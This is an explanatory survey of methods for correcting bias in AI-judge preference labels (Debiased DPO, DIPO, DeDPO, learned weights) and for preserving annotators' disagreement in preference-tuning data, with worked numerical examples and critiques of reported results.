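Below 75% agreement, the plain correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. The tuned correction always helps, but only slightly unless agreement is high. In the Google study, people agreed with one another on 73 to 77% of summary pairs. If an AI judge agreed with people that often, 500 human labels with the tuned correction would be only as precise as about 670 without it.

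The correction is more precise when the judge agrees with people on individual pairs. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer 55% of the time, as people do, but picks those pairs at random. Its average is unbiased, but it disagrees with people on about half the pairs, so the plain correction has a standard error of 0.032. A judge with a 15-point bias that otherwise follows people's choices would be more useful, because the correction removes the bias. Pooling has the opposite effect, since random errors average out and the bias stays.

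### Debiased DPO

A reward model or policy learns thousands of tendencies, and correcting each one separately would take a lot of human labels. If the 500 shared pairs cover 20 subjects equally, each subject has 25, and the plain correction for one subject has a standard error of nearly 10 points. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss instead. Their method, Debiased DPO, applies the same subtraction to the quantity that DPO minimizes:

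loss = average of ℓ(judge's label) − average of w · [ ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label) ]

The first average covers the AI-labeled pairs, and the second covers the pairs that people have also labeled. The loss ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss, which is −log σ(m) for a label that favors answer A and −log σ(−m) for a label that favors B, where m is β times the amount by which tuning has raised A's log-probability relative to B's. The weight w, explained below, is 1 when all the answers come from the same source.

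When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero and the pair contributes no correction. If the judge chose A and the person chose B, the bracket equals −m, so subtracting it adds m to the loss. Training then lowers m, which makes A less likely relative to B. Each disagreement therefore moves the model away from the judge's choice, both on that pair and on similar pairs that nobody has labeled.

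The correction can reduce the narrowing caused by an overconfident judge. In the goldfish example, people prefer the funny poem 60% of the time and the judge picks it 95% of the time. With enough human labels, the corrected loss is lowest when the policy's reward gap matches the 60/40 split. At β = 0.5, the tuned model would write the funny poem 69% of the time instead of 99.7%. This only works if the human set contains individual votes, because majority votes would exaggerate the preference again.

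A small human set leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 20 shared pairs of this kind, and a judge whose choices are unrelated to any one reader's, the corrected 60% has a standard error of about 12 points. If the estimate were one standard error too high, at 72%, the model would write the funny poem 87% of the time.

### When the answers come from different sources

The weight w is for human labels from an older project or a public dataset, whose answers may come from different models. It multiplies two ratios, one for each answer:

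w = [ p(A) / q(A) ] · [ p(B) / q(B) ]

Here p is the probability that the source of the AI-labeled answers produces a given text, and q is the same probability for the source of the human-labeled answers. If p is four times q for answer A and equal to q for answer B, the pair counts four times in the correction.

These ratios can become very large for long texts. If each token of a 100-token answer is 10% more likely under one model than under the other, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. One such pair could outweigh the rest of the human set. Developers also often don't know q and have to estimate it. Xia and colleagues avoided both problems in their experiments with Debiased DPO by drawing the human-labeled pairs at random from the same collection as the others.

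### What limits the error

Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much average reward the tuned policy loses compared with the best policy. Up to a constant, it is

(1 / βε) · [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖ ]

In this formula, v measures how complex the set of possible policies is, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and ŵ is the estimated weight. The number ε is a lower limit on the weights and on the probability that the reference model gives to any answer.

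- The first term comes from having a limited number of AI labels, N, and shrinks as the developer adds more.
- The second comes from having a limited number of human labels, n. More AI labels don't reduce it, but a judge that agrees with people more often does.
- The third comes from errors in the weights. It disappears if the human-labeled and AI-labeled answers have the same source or if the developer knows the true probabilities.

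With 10,000 AI labels, 500 human labels and 25% disagreement, the first two terms are in the ratio 0.010 to 0.022. Ten times as many AI labels would reduce the 0.010 to 0.003 but leave the larger term unchanged. Because of the factor 1/β, the bound grows as β falls.

The bound is better at showing which quantities matter than how much they matter. Any language model gives a full-length answer a tiny probability, so ε is tiny and the bound is huge. The formula also makes an imperfect judge look more helpful than it is. With 25% disagreement, the second term is half what it would be with human labels alone, but the exact calculation for the average showed a gain of only 2%.

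### How Debiased DPO performed

In the main test, Xia and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. The model wrote two continuations of each opening, and GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers treated these choices as true human labels. They made the "AI" labels by reversing a random 40% of the choices, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. A separate sentiment classifier scored the tuned models' continuations of 5,000 new openings. The win rate is the share of these continuations that it rated more positive than the starting model's.

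The researchers ran similar tests on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's conversations, where the true labels came from people. In a fourth test, a small Qwen model acted as the AI judge, and a larger Qwen model stood in for people.

| Test | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Debiased DPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
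| Conversations | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversations, small Qwen as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the difference between mixed and true labels in every test. But the first three tests simulated the judge's mistakes by flipping labels at random, and random flips don't favor long answers or familiar wording as a biased judge would. No person chose between the movie reviews, so that result concerns GPT-4o mini's preferences.

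Lowering β might also achieve some of the improvement without any correction. About a third of the labels in the mixed set were wrong, which shrinks the reward gaps the model learns, and a lower β would increase the effect of those gaps again. Xia and colleagues used default settings throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how well the mixed labels would have done with a better β.

More seriously, none of the comparisons includes a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. The flipped labels match the true ones 60% of the time. When estimating a simple average, adding labels of that quality with the tuned correction helps at most as much as collecting 4% more human labels. The plain correction, which Debiased DPO uses, makes the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. Training a policy is more complicated than estimating an average, but the true labels might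 account for nearly all of Debiased DPO's success.

The fourth test is closest to real use because a judge's actual mistakes follow patterns. The two Qwen models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, and the correction raised the win rate by about seven points. The larger model, whose preferences stood in for human ones, also judged the results.

### Correcting a win rate during training

The same researchers also propose Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), which builds on IPO instead of the Bradley-Terry formula. IPO maximizes the probability that the policy's answer beats the reference model's, minus the usual penalty for straying from the reference model. Under Bradley-Terry, unanimous labels push the rewards apart without limit, but IPO avoids this because a probability can't exceed 100%.

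For the goldfish poems, this limits narrowing. Suppose the reference model writes funny and sad poems equally often, and the judge prefers the funny one 95% of the time. A funny poem then has a 72.5% chance of beating a random poem from the reference model, and a sad one has a 27.5% chance. At β = 0.5, the exact IPO solution writes the funny poem 71% of the time, while the Bradley-Terry solution writes it 99.7% of the time. However, the two methods put rewards on different scales, so a developer might choose a lower β for IPO, which would allow more narrowing.

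DIPO repeats four steps throughout training:

1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt, and the reference model writes two.
2. The judge compares the policy's answer with each of the other two, which gives an estimated win rate.
3. The method estimates the judge's bias from the human-labeled pairs, giving more weight to answers that the current policy and the reference model are likely to write. It caps extreme weights.
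4. It subtracts the bias from the win rate and adjusts the policy to raise the corrected figure.

According to the theory, an error in the judge's probabilities causes lasting error in the estimate only if the weights are also wrong, because the two errors are multiplied. If one is off by 10% and the other by 20%, their product is 2%. When AI labels far outnumber human ones and both errors are small enough, no standard estimator of the win rate is more precise than this one.

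In practice, DIPO did worse than this suggests. On movie reviews, its win rate was 87.4%, compared with 79.9% for IPO trained on uncorrected labels and 96.4% for IPO trained on all true labels. An older, simpler form of IPO that trains on fixed pairs reached 86.8% with no correction, and on summaries it did slightly better than DIPO. A variant called DIPO+, which gives the human labels extra weight, beat DIPO in every test. Xia and colleagues limited each run to one pass through the data because generating and judging new answers takes so much computation.

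"Human" also has a loose meaning in the two-model tests. The larger Qwen model stood in for people in the Debiased DPO tests but served as the flawed AI judge in the DIPO tests, where an open OpenAI model stood in for people.

### The same correction for image models

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same corrected loss to text-to-image models. They also trained a model on only the small human set, a comparison missing from the work on text. They kept the human labels on 1,250 image pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, label another 3,750. They tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on each of two datasets. The table gives the average PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image.

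| Labels | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On the FiFA dataset, the corrected AI labels were about as useful as 3,750 extra human labels. The HPDv2 results provide little evidence either way, because even the extra human labels hardly raised the score.

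Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, agreed on only about half. Corrected CLIP labels should therefore add little or nothing to the human labels, and in three of the four combinations, scores with them were within 0.04 of those for 1,250 human labels alone. In the fourth, SD 1.5 on FiFA, the score with CLIP labels was 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen labels. The CLIP labels are unlikely to have caused that gain over human labels alone, so chance or some other effect of the training method may have contributed to the Qwen result too.

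Pham and colleagues then compared Qwen's labels with true labels in which they had reversed a random 20%, again for SD 1.5 on FiFA. The error rates were about the same, but correcting the randomly reversed labels gave a score of only 21.72, slightly below the score for human labels alone. Random flips are therefore a poor substitute for a real judge's errors. One possible reason is that a judge errs more often on close pairs, while random flips also reverse clear ones.

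Adding more AI labels hurt only the uncorrected models. With about 1,200 human labels, the uncorrected score rose to 21.82 at 8,000 AI labels, then fell to 21.69 at 98,000 as the judge's preferences outweighed the people's. The corrected score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

The paper also shows why the correction can be unstable. Pham and colleagues rewrite it as a new target label for each pair that people have labeled:

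target = judge's label + ( total pairs / human-labeled pairs ) · ( human label − judge's label )

With 1,250 human-labeled pairs out of 5,000, the multiplier is 4. If the judge gives the first image 1 and the person gives it 0, the target is 1 + 4 · (0 − 1) = −3. No probability can be −3, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model grows more confident that the person was right. A flexible model trained for long enough could keep lowering its loss without limit by growing more confident on a few hundred such disagreements. Debiased DPO has the same weakness. Pham and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps, and their proof assumes that the model's confidence stays within fixed limits.

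Automatic scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all the evaluations, so the study doesn't show which images people would choose. In comparisons between the corrected model and the model with 5,000 human labels, Gemini preferred the corrected model's images about 57% of the time and the other model's images roughly 30% of the time.

### Learning a weight for each pair

Another approach changes how much each pair counts without changing the loss function. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) multiply each pair's loss by a nonnegative weight. They choose the weights so that a reward model trained on the weighted data does well on a small set of trusted human labels, called the target set.

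Nobody could retrain a model separately for every possible change of weights. The researchers instead compute a metagradient, which estimates how a slight increase in each pair's weight would change the final loss on the target set. For a single step of training it is

−η · ( gᵢ · G )

where η is the step size, gᵢ is the gradient of pair i's loss and G is the gradient of the target loss. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a loss fastest. If the two point in similar directions, their product is positive and the metagradient is negative. Learning from pair i then also improves the model on the target set, so the pair deserves more weight.

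A single step is too short to show a pair's full effect, and weights based on single steps did much worse. Driss and colleagues usually follow the effects through 5 to 10% of the training run:

1. Give every pair a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted pairs for one segment of the run.
3. Compute the metagradient through that segment, then raise the weights of the pairs that helped and lower those of the pairs that hurt, stopping at zero.
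4. Continue to the next segment. At the end of the run, start again from the original model with the new weights.

This method takes much more compute than ordinary training. With 77,000 pairs and a model of half a billion parameters, it took about 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no method using less compute matched. To reduce the compute needed for larger models, the researchers used the small model to learn a 4,609-parameter rule that predicts a pair's weight from numerical summaries of the prompt and the two answers. They then used the rule to train models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on pairs that weren't used to learn it, and it still worked better than weighting all pairs equally.

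For the test with AI labels, Driss and colleagues took about 155,000 human comparisons from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 3 Flash labeled the same pairs, and its labels matched the human ones on 68.1% of them. The researchers then kept the human labels for 45,000 pairs and Gemini's labels for the other 110,000. The target set was 3,000 human comparisons on prompts that required expertise.

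Adding the 110,000 AI labels to the 45,000 human labels with equal weights did not improve on the human labels alone. When the method learned the weights, the mixture had the lowest loss on new expert comparisons. AI labels alone also came much closer to human labels after weighting.

Better labels may be only part of why the mixture helped. Gemini's pairs also added 110,000 prompts, and the weights could be higher for those most like the expert prompts. In a related test with only human labels, learned weights lowered the loss on science, math and coding comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so most of the improvement over guessing came from picking out relevant pairs in a general collection.

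Learned weights can also overfit the target set. When the researchers learned weights for all 155,000 human-labeled pairs, the loss on the 3,000 target pairs kept falling, but the loss on new expert comparisons fell at first and then rose. The mixture of human and AI labels showed milder signs of overfitting. The final test had only 547 comparisons, and the researchers evaluated the reward models without using them to tune a policy.

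### Why weighting is weaker than correction

A weight can make a wrong label count less, but it can't reverse the label. The judge described earlier prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs, while people prefer it in 55%. Giving the pairs where the judge chose the longer answer a weight of 0.52, and the rest a weight of 1, would bring its average down to 55% but could leave the error rate nearly unchanged. If 25% of the labels were wrong before weighting, with 20% wrongly favoring the longer answer and 5% the shorter one, 23% of the weighted total would still be wrong.

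To do better, the weights have to separate good labels from bad ones. Driss and colleagues prove that this is possible in a simplified model where about half the labels are correct and the rest share a small, consistent error. As the amount of data grows, training on the best subset removes the error completely, while training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target set leaves some of it. The proof assumes many clean labels and a perfect search over all subsets, which no real method can carry out. If a judge's bias affected every label, no choice of weights would remove it.

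Correction requires human labels and the AI judge's labels on the same pairs, but it doesn't require any of the judge's labels to be unbiased. Learned weights can work with a target set that the judge has never labeled.

### What the human set has to contain

| Method | Human labels needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered average | A random sample of the pairs, or one with known chances of selection | The judge's labels on the same pairs |
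| Debiased DPO | A random sample, or pairs from another source | The judge's labels on the same pairs; for another source, each answer's probability under both sources |
| DIPO | Comparisons of answers that the current policy might write | The judge's labels on the same pairs; a judge that can compare new answers throughout training |
| DeDPO | A random share of the image pairs (1,250 of 5,000 in the main test) | A judge that hasn't trained on those labels |
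| Learned weights | Trusted comparisons from the intended use (3,000 in the test with Gemini) | Another 100 pairs for deciding when to stop |

The need for a random sample conflicts with the advice to send doubtful pairs to people. Suppose the judge is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs. It picks the longer answer more often than people do, by 35 percentage points on those pairs and 10 on the rest, or 15 on average. If people label only the doubtful pairs, the correction subtracts 35 points from the judge's overall rate of 70% and gives 35%, when the correct rate is 55%.

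A developer can still concentrate on doubtful pairs by recording each pair's chance of selection and weighting it by one divided by that chance. If people label 300 of the 2,000 doubtful pairs and 200 of the other 8,000, the chances of selection are 15% and 2.5%. Each labeled doubtful pair then counts about 6.7 times and each of the other labeled pairs 40 times, which restores the 15-point gap. Sargent and colleagues use similar weighting for leaderboards where the next comparison depends on earlier votes. They also prove that some human comparisons must remain random as long as the judge is imperfect.

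The judge must also not have learned from the human labels used to measure its bias. If it has memorized the 500 shared labels, it will match people on those pairs, the measured gap will be zero, and the corrected average will stay at 70%. A developer who uses human labels to teach the judge, as Skywork AI did, therefore needs separate labels for the correction. Splitting one set in half would work, but Pham and colleagues warn that when labels are few, splitting them makes both the judge and the tuned model noticeably worse.

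The measured gap between human and AI labels goes out of date as the policy changes, just as an audit of the judge does. Reweighting the old human-labeled set helps only if it includes some answers like those the new policy produces.

Even a perfect correction reproduces the preferences of the people in the human set. If seven students supply the 500 labels, the correction removes the judge's bias only relative to those seven students. In the forms tested here, all these methods also target an average preference, so the opposite tastes of two groups of readers would cancel out.

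## Keeping people's disagreement in the data

Suppose ten annotators compare funny goldfish poems with sad ones. Six always choose the funny poem and four always choose the sad one. If the developer takes a majority vote, the funny poem wins every pair, and the labels are the same as if all ten people preferred funny poems.

Keeping all ten votes gives a 60/40 split, which is accurate as an average. But the reward model gives each poem a single score for all readers, and the funny poem's score is higher. At β = 0.1, the tuned model writes the funny poem 98% of the time, so the four annotators who like sad poems almost never get one.

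Average satisfaction, like win rates, favors the narrow model. A model that always writes the funny poem gives 60% of readers the kind they like. A model that writes the funny poem 60% of the time and the other kind 40% of the time does so for only 52% of readers on average. To please all ten readers, a model would have to have information about what each one likes or offer both poems.

This gets worse when tastes differ in several ways. Suppose 60% of readers prefer funny poems to sad ones, 60% prefer short poems to long ones, and 60% prefer rhyme to free verse. A majority prefers each quality of a short, funny, rhyming poem, but if these preferences are unrelated, only 22% of readers want all three.

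The same 60% can also come from a group that isn't divided. Suppose all ten annotators are nearly indifferent, and each picks the funny poem 60% of the time. If the developer asks each of them twice, each person's two answers match 52% of the time, whereas in the divided group they always match. To tell the groups apart, the developer has to record who cast each vote and ask each person the same question more than once.

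### Keeping every vote

A soft label can store several people's votes as one probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes how votes are counted for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair of answers. Each choice counts as one vote, and a tie counts as half a vote for each answer. If two annotators choose answer A, one chooses B and one calls a tie, A's soft label is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. "Clearly better" and "slightly better" count the same, so the label shows how many people preferred an answer but not how strongly.

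For a soft label p and a reward gap m between the two answers, the reward model's loss is

loss = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest when σ(m) equals p. Training on ten separate votes, six for one poem and four for the other, multiplies the loss by ten, so the best gap is the same. A developer can keep the split in either form, as long as nobody replaces it with a majority vote before training.

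A few votes give only a rough estimate of how people split. If readers split 60/40, four annotators will be unanimous 16% of the time. A common statistical remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns a 4–0 result into 5/6, or 83%, instead of 100%. *VPO* (2024) uses vote counts in preference optimization, partly because DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards without limit when a pair has a single hard label.

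Few preference datasets include each annotator's label. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), HelpSteer2 provides only combined scores, without annotators' identities. MultiPref provides individual labels from two crowd workers and two experts for each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, though some of these disagreements may involve ties. Two people who disagree have no majority, so an arbitrary rule has to decide the combined expert label for about half the pairs. Crowd workers and experts still ranked the six models in the same order, so a leaderboard would not have shown how often they disagreed about individual answers.

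Keeping individual votes in the data may not be enough to teach a reward model where people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models gave pairs with split votes about the same reward gaps as pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. In theory, the split pairs should have had smaller gaps, but to produce a small gap on a new pair, a reward model has to predict from the text that readers will disagree. It may instead give higher scores to whatever annotators prefer on average, such as more detail.

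A group of reward models can represent disagreement that a single model can't. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group so that the share of models favoring an answer matches the share of annotators who favor it. For the goldfish poems, three of five reward models would rank the funny poem first, and two would rank the sad one first. The developer would then have to tune separate policies or choose a reward model for each user, because averaging the five scores would produce a single ranking again. In some of the paper's tests, the preferences came from other reward models instead of people.

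A split vote isn't always worth preserving. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some annotators' answers reflect no preference at all. A soft label counts those answers too. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, warns that a 2–1 split could mean one annotator misread the post. Its experiments suggest that majority labels make a classifier overconfident on disputed posts, but the paper only hypothesizes that the same is true of reward models.

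### More kinds of people and more kinds of answers

Votes can't show a disagreement if everyone who votes has similar tastes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Participants filled in a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then judged answers by their own standards, without guidelines. Each rating has an anonymous ID that links it to the participant's profile, so researchers can check whether one person's choices form a pattern.

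But PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't show how ten people would divide over the same pair of responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) fill this gap with a newer dataset, Community Alignment, whose annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
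|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Labels linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Before collecting these comparisons, the researchers tested whether ordinary candidate answers give people a real choice. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using 60 everyday prompts such as requests for travel advice. For each prompt, participants chose among a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B and three answers the researchers had selected to express different values. One might appeal to religion and tradition, another might appeal to reason and social change, and the third might balance the two.

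People in every country varied widely in the values they preferred, but nearly all of the 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range of the models' scores. When a model wrote four independent answers, on average there was only a 15% chance that at least one expressed traditional values. Raising the sampling temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

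The researchers got better results with a one-sentence instruction that asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. It works much like Verbalized Sampling, but is used here to produce candidate answers for annotators.

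Zhang and colleagues tested whether the candidate answers affect what a model can learn by building three versions of PRISM with the same prompts. One used independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, one used answers from PRISM's original 21 models, and one used answers from Llama with the new instruction. A GPT-4o judge labeled every pair according to a chosen value, such as tradition. Models trained on either of the first two versions expressed that value better than they had before fine-tuning only about half the time, roughly chance. Models trained on the third did so around 70 to 90% of the time.

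Adding 20 more models did little because they shared the same leanings. The same judge labeled all three datasets, so the comparison isolates the effect of the candidate answers well. But that judge also scored the results, and no people did. Each model was tuned toward one value, so the experiment shows that models can learn a neglected preference. It didn't test whether one model can serve people with opposite preferences. When one model writes several answers in a single reply, they may differ in values but still share its style.

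### Panels and personas

A cheaper idea is to replace the ten annotators with ten AI judges. This adds variety only if the judges differ in relevant ways. When k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about

k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · c )

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391, which makes a panel of nine worth 2.18 judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

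*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. Both papers compared the judges with reference answers, so they measured shared mistakes rather than shared tastes. Still, nine judges that all favor funny poems could vote 9–0 on a pair that divides readers 60/40, and the result wouldn't show that readers disagreed.

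A developer might instead have one judge play many people, such as a retired teacher in Ohio and a student in Texas. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this by giving GPT-4o 100 personas based on the race, sex, age, education, income and party of real American respondents. Each persona answered 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's opinion surveys. The researchers then measured how many answers would have to change for the personas' totals to match the public's.

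The error was 46%. Matching the personas more closely to each question's respondents didn't help. But when the researchers dropped the personas and asked the model to estimate what percentage of people chose each option, the error fell to 22%.

Part of the problem is that tuned models are bad at making random choices. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A all 200 times. It could describe the 70/30 split accurately, but this was an easy test because the prompt stated the percentages. The survey questions are better evidence because the model had to supply the percentages itself.

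In the survey test, 57% of the persona-question combinations that the researchers repeated produced the same answer 50 times in a row. The fault is that the personas' combined answers didn't match the public's, not that individual personas were consistent, since a real person might be too. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between personas reduced the error to 36%, still well above the 22% from a direct estimate.

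Tuning seems to make the problem worse. For OLMo 2, an earlier model from Ai2, the average error on five simple sampling tasks rose from 24% for the base model to 32% after fine-tuning, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning. Base models from other families also failed some of these tasks, so tuning doesn't explain all of the error.

For preference labels, these results suggest asking the judge, "Out of 100 readers, how many would prefer the first answer?" instead of asking it to vote 100 times. This is an inference, because Jang and colleagues tested survey questions, not pairs of long answers. The model may also have seen published Pew results during training, but no such results exist for new answers, such as two new goldfish poems. Jang and colleagues caution that a developer without human data can't check the estimate for a new population.

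A judge's estimate can also be stable and wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models to estimate how likely travelers were to choose each of 300 airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. Each model's top choices settled quickly over repeated requests, but different models gave very different estimates. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50, where zero means identical distributions. Changing the persona or other details in the prompt shifted one model's estimates by only 0.13 to 0.33. A developer's choice of judge could therefore affect the estimated preferences more than how the prompt describes the public.

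Training on human votes can improve a model's estimates of how people's answers are divided. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the percentages of people who chose each answer in Pew surveys. On new questions, the average distance between the model's percentages and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the sampling temperature once for all questions reduced it only to 0.17.

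However, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively. That matters less if the model only has to predict votes, so a developer could train a separate judge on the Community Alignment prompts with ten or more annotators and leave the policy unchanged. The judge would still need testing on topics outside its training data, because Jo found that improvement on one topic carried over to another only when people's views on the two were related.

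### Rewarding variety during training

Training can also favor variety directly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how developers choose the two answers in a pair. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold sets how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good, and how far above the bottom score it can be and still count as bad. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, answers above 7 are good and those below 3 are bad.
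3. The method pairs the most unusual good answer with the most ordinary bad one. It can measure how unusual an answer is by the model's own probability, by how often its words appear in the other answers, or by asking a language model.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the unusual good answer.

With a threshold of zero, DivPO is ordinary training on the best and worst answers. In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters invented people, each with a first name, birthplace and job. After ordinary DPO on new answers generated throughout training, 8.5% of these details were distinct on average. After DivPO, 54.1% were distinct, and the average score from a separate reward model was slightly higher.

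In a harder test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. At a threshold of 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then turned the lists into short stories, 16 for each title:

| Source of the word lists | Distinct words in the stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 766 | 0.1609 |
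| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, 50% threshold | 921 | 0.1528 |

The gain is much smaller in finished stories. At the 30% threshold, the stories had 15% more distinct words than DPO's and scored about 2% lower on quality. At the 50% threshold, they had 30% more and scored about 7% lower. A reward model supplied the quality scores, so the test doesn't show whether readers would notice the lower quality or value the variety.

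DivPO also can't preserve a preference for answers that the reward model scores poorly. If training on majority votes led the reward model to give sad goldfish poems low scores, a sad poem never enters the set of good answers. DivPO would then produce a wider range of funny poems, which doesn't help readers who want sad ones.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward variety across a group of stories. Their method first trains a model on more fiction, then has it write several stories for each prompt. An AI judge sorts these by genre, style and tone. A story gets a higher reward when the group is spread evenly across these categories and when its names differ from those in the other stories, but only if it meets a minimum standard of quality, so that the model isn't rewarded for varied nonsense. On average, the method scored more than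 9% higher on measures of variety than the alternatives.

The method aims for equal numbers of humorous, somber and neutral stories, whatever share of readers wants each, so the mix may not represent readers' preferences. Changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model involves a similar compromise. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) found that the usual KL penalty typically matched preferences best but reduced variety, and that other penalties increased variety but weakened the match somewhat.

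### Choosing whom to ask

Most developers can't afford ten votes on every pair, so they have to decide whose labels to buy. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study models that predict a user's choices from a profile of that user. An AI judge labels every pair for every person, and a limited number of human labels replace some of the AI ones. If the judge predicts the six lovers of funny poems well and the other four badly, choosing people at random spends most of the budget on the six whose choices the judge already predicts well.

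The researchers score how well the labels represent each person. The score, U, is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels, and a human label counts as having no error. The value of asking person i about a pair is then roughly proportional to

s · wᵢ · ( Uᵢ + 0.5 )^(ρ − 1)

Here, s is the expected error of the AI label, wᵢ is a weight for people the developer wants to prioritize, and ρ controls how much extra attention goes to people with low scores. At ρ = 1, only the error and the weight matter. At ρ = −5, a label for someone with a score of 0.75 is worth about twice as much as an equally informative one for someone with a score of 0.90.

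The AI label's error is unknown until the person answers, so the method estimates it using three larger models. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred and the larger models average 30%. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If the larger models also averaged 90%, it would be 0.09. The method buys the most valuable human label, updates that person's score, and repeats until the budget runs out.

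When humans labeled 20% of pairs, with priority for both a chosen group and people with low scores, the tuned models achieved 75 to 86% of the improvement in average prediction that labeling every pair would have brought. The best alternative method achieved 50 to 59%. In absolute terms, the difference was only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale.

With ρ at 1, doubling the weight on a random tenth of the people raised the quality of their labels by 9 to 10 points but lowered the average and the scores of the worst-represented people. Lowering ρ to −5 recovered part of both losses. The choice of whom to prioritize hardly affected the trained models, though. Across four settings in two regions, no measure of how well they predicted the choices of people in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points. Picking pairs where the AI label was likely to be wrong seems to have mattered much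 more than deciding whom to prioritize.

The training experiments used written profiles with synthetic preferences in place of real people, and the researchers simulated buying human labels by revealing stored ones. Three larger models may be much better at predicting a synthetic person's preferences than those of a real person with inconsistent tastes. Thirteen human raters compared some of the finished models' answers, but they judged how well each answer suited a profile, not whether they liked it themselves.

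### When agreement is the goal

On factual questions, preserving disagreement can preserve mistakes. Suppose 30% of annotators choose an answer that names the wrong South African president. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.5, a model tuned on every vote gives the wrong name 16% of the time. Tuning on majority votes from nine annotators lowers that to about 1%. Majority voting discarded the preferences of four readers in the poetry example, but it helps here because the minority is wrong.

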